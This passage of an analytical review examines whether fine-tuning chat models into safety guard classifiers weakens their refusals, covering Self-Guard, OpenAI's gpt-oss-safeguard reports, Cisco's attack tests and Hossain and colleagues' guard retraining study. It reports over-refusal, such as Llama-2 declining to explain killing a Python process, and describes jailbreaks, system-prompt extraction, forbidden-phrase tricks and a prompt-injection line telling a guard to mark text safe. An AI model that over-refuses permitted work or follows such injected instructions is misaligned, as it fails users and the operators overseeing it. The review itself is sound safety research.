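The BoolQ model that Eiras and colleagues trained may not have behaved this way, because it doesn't seem to have learned the task properly. It got 32.9% of true/false questions right, while guessing would get about half. Many of its replies probably contained no answer the scoring script could recognize. Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.8% on BoolQ in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. BoolQ is therefore the least informative dataset in the study by Eiras and colleagues, although it is the one most like a guard's training data. HellaSwag is better evidence, since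 accuracy there rose from 26.9% to 93.6% and the model still gave no harmful answers to Harmful Instructions. But that model too could have been replying with option letters.

The same doubt applies to Llama 3 8B. Its fall from 17% to 0% on Harmful Questions could mean that the model refused more often or that it had started answering everything as if it were a PIQA question, and only reading the replies could show which happened.

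The small improvements on Harmful Questions for Llama 2 don't mean much either. All the rates are whole numbers, which suggests a set of about 100 questions, so a fall from 19% to 17% is about two questions. The replies also involved some randomness. The researchers compared all eight models with one measurement of the original, so if that 19% was slightly too high by chance, all eight would look safer.

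### A cautious model and gentle training

Llama 2 7B Chat was a favorable model to test because it refused 78% of those 50 harmless questions before any fine-tuning, so it could lose some refusals and still refuse harmful requests. The training was also mild. Eiras and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, taken from Qi and colleagues, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA with a rate ten times higher. More passes through PIQA in the usual format didn't noticeably increase harm, but Zhang and colleagues later found that task-specific training made Mistral substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

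The rewritten examples partly answer this objection, since training on them did plenty of damage under the same mild settings. They are also a better comparison than the one Eiras and colleagues emphasize, between their own 0% and the rates Qi and colleagues measured after training on Alpaca and Dolly. Qi's group used different prompts and a different grader, which could explain part of that gap.

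A person checked the classifier's verdicts on 120 replies and agreed with 92.5% of them. All the replies came from models trained on HellaSwag or MMLU, so the check didn't cover true/false answers.

The biggest difference from guard training is again what the models read. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.14% of the examples in the usual format. Eiras and colleagues give good reason to think that training a cautious chat model to choose answers to harmless questions won't make it start giving harmful answers, but evidence about training on harmful text has to come from models that learned to judge such text.

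### Teaching a model to tag its own answers

*Self-Guard* (2023) is an early and fairly detailed attempt to make a chat model safer by teaching it to recognize harm. The first of its two training stages is similar to the training of a safety classifier.

In stage 1, the researchers took 3,500 of the most toxic comments from a public dataset and 3,500 comments with a toxicity score of zero. They told the model which comments were harmful and had it write a reason for each label. They then trained it for one pass through the data to write the reason and then a conclusion, such as "Therefore, the content is harmful."

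Stage 2 teaches the model to end each of its own answers with a tag, [harmful] or [harmless]. The researchers used 447 harmless questions from Alpaca and 447 harmful questions, each with an answer and the right tag. The model usually declined the harmful questions, so they used a jailbreak to get answers from it. They then trained the model on these examples for ten passes. In use, a short program reads the tag and replaces any reply marked [harmful] with a fixed message.

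Stage 2 is therefore a long way from guard training, because the model learns to write harmful answers.

The main test, Typical Jailbreak, contains 200 harmful questions, each posed plainly and then again under nine jailbreaks. On this test, attack success for Vicuna 1.5, a chatbot with little safety training, fell from 57.8% to 7.15%. The second test, Wild Jailbreak, combines 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policies restricted with jailbreaks collected from the internet. The researchers also trained models on stage 2 alone to find out how much stage 1 contributed.

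| Test | Model | Stage 2 only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Jailbreak | Vicuna 1.1 | 9.75% | 5.20% |
| Typical Jailbreak | Vicuna 1.5 | 18.85% | 7.15% |
| Typical Jailbreak | LLaMA-2-Chat | 4.00% | 4.80% |
| Wild Jailbreak | Vicuna 1.1 | 46.23% | 38.15% |
| Wild Jailbreak | Vicuna 1.5 | 34.54% | 28.90% |
| Wild Jailbreak | LLaMA-2-Chat | 41.25% | 36.90% |

Training to judge harm improved both versions of Vicuna on both tests. LLaMA-2-Chat is the more relevant model because it had extensive safety training, and so had refusal behavior that fine-tuning could weaken. Stage 1 improved its score on Wild Jailbreak but not on Typical Jailbreak, where the rate rose by 0.8 points. That is about 16 prompts in 2,000, too few to count as evidence of damage.

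### What the Self-Guard scores count

All these scores include the tag filter. If the model writes a harmful answer and tags it [harmful], the filter hides it from the user and the attack fails. The ablation therefore mostly measures how well a model tags its answers, and training on 7,000 examples of judging harm very likely helps with that.

The method also does nothing to encourage refusal. The researchers want the model to answer every question in detail and leave safety to the tag, which they see as a way out of the conflict between being helpful and being harmless. In one of their examples, Vicuna 1.1 refused a plain question about getting into someone else's online accounts but gave a short, vague list under a jailbreak. After Self-Guard training, the same jailbreak drew a longer and more specific list, which ended with [harmful]. The filter would have caught it, so this counts as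 a successful defense, but anyone running the model without the filter would get a more harmful answer than before.

LLaMA-2-Chat also seems to have lost some refusals. On Wild Jailbreak, the original model did significantly better than Vicuna 1.5 with Self-Guard, which had an attack success rate of 28.9%, so its own rate must have been lower than that. After Self-Guard training, its rate was 36.9%. Some of the increase may come from the scoring. The test counts a harmless reply to a harmful question as a successful attack when the model correctly tags it [harmless], so even a polite refusal could count against the model. Many of the questions ask for things like legal or financial advice, which OpenAI restricted but few people would call harmful. LLaMA-2-Chat also became less likely to refuse harmless questions. Before the training, it declined to explain how to kill a Python process, and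 afterward it explained how.

*Self-Guard* doesn't tabulate safety scores for its models trained on stage 1 alone, which would be its most useful numbers for guards. The researchers trained these models and ran both tests on them. This is almost exactly the experiment needed, which is to teach a chat model to judge harm and then send it harmful requests. But they were checking whether the models would add tags without stage 2, and concluded that stage 2 was necessary when they found no tags. *Self-Guard* therefore doesn't show that refusal survives training on judgments.

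### Newer work on judgments and reasons

A few other studies train a model on judgments or reasons and then examine the model's own replies. Most combine the judging with something else that could explain the improvement.

*Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks* (2023) trained Alpaca, a chatbot that had no safety training, on analyses of what was wrong with harmful answers. The share of its replies that were harmless rose by a relative 35.2%, and it reached 72.4% when Alpaca itself had written the harmful answers being analyzed. This is evidence that training on analyses of bad answers can improve a model's own answers. However, Alpaca had hardly any refusals to lose, and the training set also contained a harmless response to every instruction.

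*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a model's own judgments as its reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, then judges whether the request and each reply are harmful. If it judges the request harmful, it earns 1 point for each safe reply and loses 1 point for each harmful one. The average attack success rate over four kinds of jailbreak fell from 34% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81% to 0% for Qwen2.5 7B. The training acts directly on the replies, so the result is weak evidence about a guard, which gets no reward for answering safely.

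Ding and colleagues also report that a small amount of extra training on examples labeled as harmful made the model's replies even safer. They think this worked because the reinforcement learning had already linked the model's judgments to its behavior. If they are right, the benefit may not appear in an ordinary chat model, where that link is weaker.

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave base models from the Qwen3 family about 200 million tokens of extra training on documents and worked reasoning about what a user wants, which facts matter and what could happen if the model answers. The reasoning covers half a dozen such questions, which apply equally to a math problem and to an attempt to steal passwords. Average attack success fell from 30.4% to 8.4% for the smallest model, from 34.1% to 6.6% for the middle one and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the largest. The models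 largely kept this safety through later fine-tuning on general data alone, which usually erodes it.

This makes it plausible that a model taught why a request is harmful retains its safety better than one taught only to decline. But the training data also include the answers, which for unsafe prompts are refusals or safe alternatives, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the effects of refusal statements and reasons more carefully, though for a different purpose, by comparing safety training on replies that contain a refusal statement with training on replies that give reasons. Refusal statements made models more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, and reasons specific to the request worked better than generic ones. A guard that learns to explain its verdicts might benefit in a similar way, but here too the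 models were learning how to reply to a user.

Studies of guard models tend to measure how well the guards classify rather than their own refusal behavior. *ThinkGuard* (2025) trains a guard to write a critique along with its label and reports a gain in classification accuracy. *SecureBreak* (2026) describes fine-tuning on safe and unsafe labels as improving "safety alignment when judging responses", which refers to how accurately the models label other models' responses, not to whether the models themselves became safer.

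### What judge training does to other abilities

Guards are one kind of judge model. Developers fine-tune judge models to grade answers for quality as well as safety, and research on them gives some idea of how much of the original chat model remains after fine-tuning.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that a judge fine-tuned on a single task with a fixed prompt template had "degenerated into a task-specific classifier". A much simpler model, built only to classify text, did about as well on the same task. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges had trouble grading responses from models newer than the ones in their training data, but had little trouble with responses from older models.

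*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) suggests, by contrast, that training a model to judge doesn't have to narrow its abilities. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 32B in two stages to analyze a request step by step and critique the answers. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation, it scored about as well as the official chat version.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the judges learned to respond. Writing out an analysis uses many of the skills a chatbot needs, while choosing a verdict in a fixed template uses very few. If so, a guard that learns only to write "safe" or "unsafe" is more likely to become a narrow classifier than one that also learns to explain itself, and it would probably answer harmful requests in ordinary chat with labels. A guard that writes explanations would keep more of its ability to hold a conversation,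 making it more able both to refuse and to comply.

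## The closest direct test: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released two guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it had made from its chat models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the guards gives scores for all four as ordinary chatbots, so it comes closer than any other published work to measuring a model's safety in chat before and after guard training. The guards practiced judging harmful text, and experiments with movie reviews or true/false questions don't show what effect that practice has.

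On the harder of OpenAI's two tests of harmful requests, both guards gave unsafe replies somewhat more often than the chat models they came from. Their performance dropped more on obeying standing instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI advises against using the guards for chat, but it ran these tests because the weights are public and someone might use the guards that way anyway.

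### How OpenAI made the guards

All four are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The two larger models have about 117 billion weights each, and the two smaller ones have about 21 billion each. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the chat models learned to refuse through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the developer's safety policies and trains it to reason about whether they allow a request. The chat models therefore had plenty of refusal behavior to lose. They had also already been trained to apply a policy to a request, so fine-tuning them into safety classifiers may have changed them less than it would change a chat model trained only on examples of refusals.

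A gpt-oss-safeguard model takes a written policy and some content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the guards as an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning on labeling tasks, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. If OpenAI trained the public guards the same way, they learned from their own reasoning, whereas most guards learn to copy someone else's answers. In an experiment described earlier, a small Llama model lost much less safety when it trained on its own answers than on other people's, so OpenAI's method could weaken refusals less than most guard training does.

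OpenAI hasn't disclosed the full contents of the guards' training data, though it says it added no biological or cybersecurity data. The training may have included examples of safe replies to harmful requests. If so, the results would understate the effect of learning to label. There is some sign that the training went beyond labeling, since OpenAI says it also trained the guards on conversations with conflicting instructions.

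Whatever the training data were, they changed how the models judge content. On an internal test that requires a model to classify each text correctly under several policies at once, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.3% for the larger model and from 32.1% to 43.6% for the smaller one. So the small changes in chat safety can't be explained by the training having little effect overall.

### A safety score that doesn't count refusals

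OpenAI scores its tests of harmful requests with a metric called not_unsafe. A language model grades each reply against the relevant OpenAI policy, and the score is the share of replies with nothing unsafe in them. A score of 0.950 means that 5% of replies were graded unsafe, so 1 minus the score is close to an attack success rate.

The metric also counts labels, nonsense, and careful answers that leave out the dangerous part as passes, so it isn't a refusal rate. OpenAI increasingly wants models to give that kind of careful answer. Its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how it trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it safely can, and gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework and might be planning a holiday display or building explosives.

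*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorted the replies of 21 open models into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. Across the models, it found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.7% and gave unsafe answers to 11.7%. A guard could therefore keep its not_unsafe score while refusing much more or much less than before.

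Al Hasan and Biswas also had two different models grade the replies. The graders largely agreed on how often the tested models refused harmless prompts, but differed substantially on how often those models gave harmful answers. OpenAI's score depends on the less stable judgment, whether an answer is harmful, and OpenAI doesn't say in its report how often its grader agreed with people.

There is good evidence that the guards could still answer questions in chat and didn't just reply with labels or nonsense. On OpenAI's test of multiple-choice knowledge questions in 14 languages, with the models set to reason at length, the larger guard averaged 80.9% against 81.3% for its chat model, and the smaller guard 76.8% against 75.7%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger guard answered 14.2% correctly, down from 16.8%, and the smaller one 7.2%, up from 6.7%. A model that replied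 to everything with a verdict would get almost none of those right. This makes it more likely that a good safety score reflects a real refusal or a safe answer.

### Harmful requests

OpenAI's older test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, covers eight groups of requests that its policies prohibit. Nearly every recent OpenAI model does well on it, and the company says it no longer usefully measures progress. All four gpt-oss models scored at least 0.947 in every group. The largest fall was in sexual exploitation, where the larger model went from 1.000 to 0.970. Scores in that group move in steps of about 0.01, which suggests roughly 100 prompts, so the fall may come from just three replies.

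The Production Benchmarks are more useful because they are harder. They consist of conversations that resemble what ChatGPT users write, many with several turns, and the harmful request is less obvious. These are the not_unsafe scores, with changes in percentage points:

| Category | 120b chat | 120b guard | Change | 20b chat | 20b guard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 0.895 | 0.872 | −2.3 | 0.901 | 0.868 | −3.3 |
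| Personal data | 0.888 | 0.925 | +3.7 | 0.921 | 0.906 | −1.5 |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.832 | 0.767 | −6.5 | 0.819 | 0.778 | −4.1 |
| Sexual/illicit | 0.919 | 0.925 | +0.6 | 0.852 | 0.918 | +6.6 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.967 | 0.945 | −2.2 | 0.866 | 0.967 | +10.1 |
| Extremism | 0.932 | 0.923 | −0.9 | 0.951 | 0.921 | −3.0 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.898 | 0.828 | −7.0 | 0.829 | 0.797 | −3.2 |
| Illicit/nonviolent | 0.692 | 0.674 | −1.8 | 0.656 | 0.585 | −7.1 |
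| Illicit/violent | 0.817 | 0.792 | −2.5 | 0.744 | 0.657 | −8.7 |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.950 | 0.864 | −8.6 | 0.893 | 0.835 | −5.8 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.910 | 0.831 | −7.9 | 0.899 | 0.860 | −3.9 |
| Unweighted mean (not OpenAI's) | 0.882 | 0.850 | −3.2 | 0.848 | 0.827 | −2.2 |

OpenAI doesn't average the categories. The means in the last row count each category equally, however many conversations it contains. On average, the share of unsafe replies rises from about 11.8% for the larger chat model to about 15.0% for its guard, a relative increase of about a quarter. For the smaller pair, it rises from about 15.2% to about 17.3%, or by about a seventh.

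Some categories changed much more than the averages. When users expressed an intent to harm themselves, the larger model's rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 13.6%. On requests involving violent crime, the smaller model's rate rose from 25.6% to 34.3%. But the smaller model's rate fell from 13.4% to 3.3% on sexual content involving minors. An improvement that large would be surprising if guard training only weakened refusals. It could come from safety data in the training mix, better judgment about that kind of content, or chance.

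### Is that "on par"?

OpenAI concludes that the guards "generally perform on par" with the chat models, with minor losses in some production categories and gains in others. That is fair for the standard test, but it understates how lopsided the changes are on the production test. Scores fell in nine of the eleven categories for each model, and eight categories fell for both. If training made no difference and every category were equally likely to rise or fall, a model would show nine or more falls only about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the categories as independent, which they aren't quite, since two concern self-harm and several concern threats or hate. Even so, a small general decline is a more likely explanation than random movement around zero.

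OpenAI has described differences of about the same size in different ways. In August 2025, it wrote that both gpt-oss chat models tended to "significantly outperform" o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model, on the same production test. The equal-weighted average for gpt-oss-20b is about 2.2 points above o4-mini's 0.826. The smaller guard scored about 2.2 points below gpt-oss-20b, level with o4-mini, and OpenAI called that result "on par."

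Both guards still have respectable safety scores after these losses. The larger guard's average is above o4-mini's and above the 0.812 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had offered to ChatGPT users. It is almost the same as gpt-oss-20b's average, so turning the larger model into a guard reduced its safety about as much as switching to the smaller chat model would have. The losses are also far smaller than the increase of roughly 16 points that Qi and colleagues measured in Llama 2's harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca, although their prompts and grading were different.

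OpenAI doesn't give the sample size for each category, so it's unclear how much weight any single result deserves. For example, the score for self-harm intent fell from 0.950 to 0.864, a difference of 8.6 points. With 100 conversations for each model, the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points. With 1,000, it would be about 2.5 points, and the fall would be well outside the margin of error. OpenAI also gives no error bars and doesn't say whether it ran the tests more than once. It doesn't say how much reasoning the models did in the safety tests either, though users can set this to low, medium or high.

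The chat models' safety scores in the October report match those in the August model card to the third decimal place, so OpenAI probably reused them instead of testing the chat models again alongside the guards. If OpenAI changed the grader or the test conversations in the nearly three months between the reports, that would account for some of the difference between the chat models and the guards. Nothing in either document suggests such a change, but a careful before-and-after experiment would test both models at the same time.

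### Jailbreaks

OpenAI's jailbreak test inserts requests from its disallowed-content test into known jailbreaks from a collection called StrongReject. The same kind of grader then scores the replies.

Here, the larger guard matched or slightly beat its chat model in all four groups of prompts, with gains of at most 0.6 points. The smaller guard scored lower than its chat model in all four. The score fell from 0.960 to 0.916 for non-violent crime, from 0.979 to 0.942 for violence, from 0.982 to 0.959 for abuse, disinformation and hate, and from 0.970 to 0.963 for sexual content. On average, the smaller model's share of unsafe replies about doubled, from 2.7% to 5.5%.

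The jailbreak test may be too easy to show that a larger model can be trained as a guard without becoming easier to jailbreak. The larger chat model already scored at least 0.979 in every group, and the jailbreaks are publicly known, so OpenAI could have trained its models to resist them. On the harder production conversations, the larger model's score fell more than the smaller one's.

### Holding to standing instructions

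The largest losses came in tests of what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. Under it, a system message outranks a developer's message, which outranks a user's message. For example, if a company tells its chatbot never to reveal a password, a user shouldn't be able to get the chatbot to reveal it.

In two of the tests, a user tries to extract the system prompt or to make the model say "access granted", which the system message allows only if a secret condition is met. In the other four, the system or developer message tells the model to withhold a certain phrase or password, and the user tries to trick the model into writing it. Higher scores are better.

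| Test | 120b chat → guard | 20b chat → guard |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 0.832 → 0.993 | 0.881 → 0.867 |
| Not saying "access granted" unless the secret condition is met | 0.780 → 0.728 | 0.639 → 0.512 |
| Phrase protection, system message | 0.912 → 0.807 | 0.793 → 0.642 |
| Password protection, system message | 0.965 → 1.000 | 0.947 → 0.930 |
| Phrase protection, developer message | 0.909 → 0.789 | 0.661 → 0.439 |
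| Password protection, developer message | 1.000 → 0.991 | 0.946 → 0.921 |

OpenAI's table of the phrase and password scores mistakenly labels two columns "gpt-oss-safeguard-120b". The second must be the smaller guard, because it comes right after gpt-oss-20b.

Ten of the twelve scores fell. When a developer's message forbade a phrase, the larger guard produced it 21.1% of the time, up from 9.1% before guard training, and the smaller guard 56.1% of the time, up from 33.9%. OpenAI acknowledges that the guards tend to do worse on these tests and says more research is needed to understand why. It had used nearly the same sentence in August, when the chat models did worse than o4-mini on the same tests. The smaller chat model was already weak at protecting a forbidden phrase, scoring 0.661 against 0.912 for o4-mini.

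These failures matter to the question because OpenAI taught the chat models to refuse and to follow the hierarchy in the same stage of training. They aren't lost refusals in the usual sense, since the words "access granted" are harmless. Guard training seems to have disturbed hierarchy-following much more than refusal, even though OpenAI says it trained the guards on the hierarchy directly.

In the table, phrase protection fell sharply, while password protection changed by at most 3.5 points. This may be because guards learn to discuss the message in front of them. A user trying to draw out a forbidden phrase may well include it in the message, but wouldn't normally know the password. A guard that wrote "the user wants me to say access granted" would fail the phrase test by quoting it. That would be a side effect of analyzing messages, and less worrying than a general disregard for instructions.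 OpenAI has published no transcripts, so this is only a guess.

If the disregard is real, it could also affect how the guards classify text. OpenAI recommends putting the text to be judged in the user message, and a hostile author could add a line to that text telling the guard to mark it as safe. The hierarchy tests don't include a moderation policy, so they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

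### An outside test

Cisco, which sells software for protecting AI systems, tested the same four models in 2026. Its researchers tried to draw prohibited content from them with jailbreaks and prompt injections, both in single messages and over longer conversations. Cisco's *How safe are gpt oss safeguard models* gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Size | Single message, chat → guard | Conversation, chat → guard |
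|---|---|---|
| 120b | 7.24% → 12.33% | 61.22% → 78.57% |
| 20b | 14.17% → 17.55% | 79.59% → 91.84% |

Both guards were easier to attack than their chat models in both settings. Cisco describes this as "inconsistent security improvements", which is more favorable than its overall figures support, though the guards may have done better against some individual techniques. As in OpenAI's production test, the larger guard's results were very close to the smaller chat model's.

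Cisco found a bigger effect than OpenAI did, including in the larger model, which had held up against OpenAI's jailbreaks. This difference would make sense if guard training mainly weakens resistance to persistent or unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI used known jailbreaks, while Cisco's attackers could adjust their approach during a conversation. The production conversations, where OpenAI's larger guard also got worse, often have several turns too.

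In its post, Cisco doesn't explain how it graded replies or whether it used the harmony format that the guards require, and a successful prompt injection isn't necessarily a harmful answer. Cisco doesn't give sample sizes either, but all four conversation rates are multiples of 1/98, which suggests 98 conversations per model. If so, chance would rarely produce gaps of 17 and 12 points. Cisco also has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection, which gives it a reason to report high attack rates for all four models, but no obvious reason to make the guards look worse than the chat models.

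### Other guards

No other guard developer appears to have published a comparable test, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have released newer versions of these guards to repeat it on. OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, provides new written policies for the existing models. Outside researchers have mostly used gpt-oss-safeguard as a classifier. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares how well the 20b version and other guards label content, and *OwlSight* (2026) uses it to look for problems in other models' reasoning.

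Testing Meta's recent guards in chat wouldn't help much to answer this question, because those models had little refusal behavior to weaken. The 1B model in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) started from a pretrained Llama that had not been through chat training, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the same of Llama Guard 3 8B.

Guards that write only a label still have no direct test. The gpt-oss-safeguard models reason at length before each verdict, which may be why they could still answer questions in chat. A guard that has learned to write only "unsafe" may not keep that ability. Anyone with the hardware could test this on ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or Qwen3Guard-Gen, because all three began as chat models and their developers have released both the guards and the models they came from.

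## What happens when a finished guard model is fine-tuned again

OpenAI's comparison looked at turning a chat model into a guard. A company can also download a finished guard and fine-tune it again on its own policies, its customers' language or the latest jailbreaks. This can weaken the guard's remaining refusals and make its labels less accurate. Label accuracy matters much more to anyone using the model as a guard.

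The evidence on refusals comes from one study, in which Hossain and colleagues trained three guards on ordinary chat data and reported severe damage. A computing fault may explain their most dramatic result. Other researchers retrained guards on labeled examples and measured how accurately the guards labeled prompts. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held up well in the best-documented cases, but a guard trained only on new attacks may start flagging harmless prompts too.

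### Three guards trained on Alpaca

Hossain and colleagues were considering AI agents. They reason that a company might fine-tune a medical assistant on clinical conversations and then fine-tune its guard model the same way. They trained Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard for three passes through 2,000 random Alpaca examples. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. The learning rate was low, at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the run took about 188 updates.

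Alpaca doesn't represent that scenario well. A hospital adapting a guard would presumably train it on clinical messages labeled safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead trains a model to write full answers to requests, which is closer to turning a guard back into a chatbot.

The researchers sent each model 20 harmful prompts and classified the replies by keyword. They also trained a second copy of each guard with a protective penalty called FW-SSR, explained below.

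| Guard | Version | Refused | Complied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Granite Guardian | After Alpaca | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian | After Alpaca with FW-SSR | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | After Alpaca | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | After Alpaca with FW-SSR | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 0% | 65% |
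| WildGuard | After Alpaca | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| WildGuard | After Alpaca with FW-SSR | 20% | 0% | 80% |

With 20 prompts, each reply accounts for five percentage points of the refusal rate. Twenty prompts can't establish the "complete erasure of refusal behavior" that the researchers report for Granite, because zero refusals out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. But Granite's fall from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance. WildGuard's fall from seven to one is weaker evidence of a real change, since a gap that large would turn up about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. Llama Guard's rise from one refusal to three is too small to be evidence of a change.

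Before it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, Llama Guard probably answered mostly with labels, which the keywords don't detect as refusals, so its refusal count was already near zero and could hardly fall. The count may have risen slightly afterward because training on Alpaca made the model write sentences again, and a few of those sentences were refusals.

IBM trained the Granite guard to answer "Yes" or "No", yet before it was fine-tuned again, it apparently still declined 17 of 20 harmful requests (85%). If the keywords caught real refusals, much of the chat model's refusal behavior survived guard training. But Hossain and colleagues didn't test the Granite chat model on the same prompts, so we can't tell how much of that behavior guard training removed.

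### More harmful answers from WildGuard

For WildGuard, the researchers also measured attack success on four standard sets of harmful prompts, using Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 392 prompts, which makes this much stronger evidence than the keyword test.

| Prompt set | Original | After Alpaca | Rise, in points | After Alpaca with FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
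| All four sets | 9.2% | 17.1% | 7.9 | 3.6% |
| AdvBench | 14.0% | 27.0% | 13.0 | 5.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 9.4% | 18.8% | 9.4 | 3.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 7.0% | 13.0% | 6.0 | 4.0% |
| HarmBench | 6.2% | 9.4% | 3.2 | 2.1% |

WildGuard gave about 36 harmful replies before fine-tuning on Alpaca and about 67 after. The increase appears in all four sets and is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge, Llama Guard 3, is a weak point because it can mark one-word replies as harmful. That error would affect the original WildGuard most, since it was trained to write labels, so it would tend to make the measured increase too small.

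WildGuard may have had little refusal behavior to lose. It seems to have started from a base model with little safety training, and it may have given few harmful answers at first only because it had been trained to write labels. Fine-tuning on Alpaca would then have trained it to answer questions instead. This explanation differs from the one Hossain and colleagues give, but the danger to users is the same.

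Their breakdown into 22 categories adds little because each category seems to contain only 10 or 16 prompts. The sharpest rise, from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking, is probably just three more successful attacks. The researchers write that attack success rose in 14 categories, but their table shows a rise in 11, a fall in two and no change in nine.

### Measuring how a guard separates harmful prompts

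The study's larger claim is about what happens inside the models. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at each position in the text. In WildGuard, each list has 4,096 numbers. Hossain and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. They averaged each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives a direction pointing from "harmless" to "harmful".

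They then added other directions in which the prompts differed from one another, found with a standard technique called singular value decomposition, and kept the top 32 as the model's "safety subspace". Four measures track what fine-tuning does to it:

- Safety drift is how far the activations move within the 32 directions.
- The drift ratio compares that movement with the total movement in all directions.
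- The Fisher score is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, divided by how widely the prompts in each group scatter:

$$\text{Fisher score} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

- CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the pattern of similarities among prompts before and after training. A value of 1 means the pattern is unchanged, and 0 means nothing of it remains.

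Only one of the 32 directions is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. The 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones can define at most 57 independent directions, and the researchers keep more than half of them. Most of what they call the safety subspace therefore reflects how prompts within each group differ in topic and wording. The harmless prompts are also all factual questions, so even the main direction may partly separate questions from requests.

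These are the results at the last layer:

| Measure | Granite Guardian | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drift | 48.64 | 45.99 | 17.21 |
| Drift ratio | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Fisher score, before → after | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between averages, before → after | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Cosine similarity to original activations | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
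| CKA | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict a guard's safety better than drift does, and that developers should monitor both. Their table doesn't support this well. Llama Guard and WildGuard ended with the same CKA, though Llama Guard refused slightly more than before and WildGuard refused much less. WildGuard's Fisher score rose as its refusals fell. Only Granite fits the claim neatly, and its numbers most need checking.

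### Granite's zeros

After training, Granite's Fisher score, distance between averages, cosine similarity and CKA were all 0.00. Even very damaging fine-tuning rarely produces exact zeros, especially with a small adapter, a low learning rate and fewer than 200 updates.

All four zeros would appear if the software recorded every activation as zero. Both averages would then be zero, and so would the distance between them. The Fisher score, cosine similarity and CKA would also be zero if the code had the usual safeguards against dividing by zero. The software could record zeros if calculations at reduced precision overflowed and returned invalid numbers, which some programs replace with zeros. A real collapse, in which the model treated all prompts alike, could explain three of the zeros, but the cosine similarity would probably not be exactly zero.

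The other Granite results are consistent with a fault. A model with zeros at its last layer has no information about the prompt when it chooses its next word, so it would write nonsense, and keyword matching would label all of its replies "neither". The researchers took the drift ratio of 0.77 as a sign that training mainly affected the safety directions, but if the new activations were all zero, the ratio would depend only on the original activations. In Hossain and colleagues' heatmap of drift at four layers, the fine-tuned Granite model also appears to have a value only for the last layer, while Llama Guard has values for all four.

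However, in a plot of the same layer, the distance between the two groups falls from 20.39 to 0.04 rather than to zero. The plotting method might explain the nonzero value, since the plot uses a different scale from the table.

I infer the possibility of a fault from their numbers; Hossain and colleagues don't discuss it. It would be easy to test by inspecting the raw activations and repeating the run with another random seed. Until someone does, I wouldn't rely on the fall from 85% to 0%.

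### Are guards more fragile than chat models?

Hossain and colleagues explain Granite's result with what they call the specialization hypothesis. They suggest that a guard represents harm in a few directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts very efficiently, while a chat model's representation is more spread out. Fine-tuning that disturbs the guard's few directions would then destroy its safety completely.

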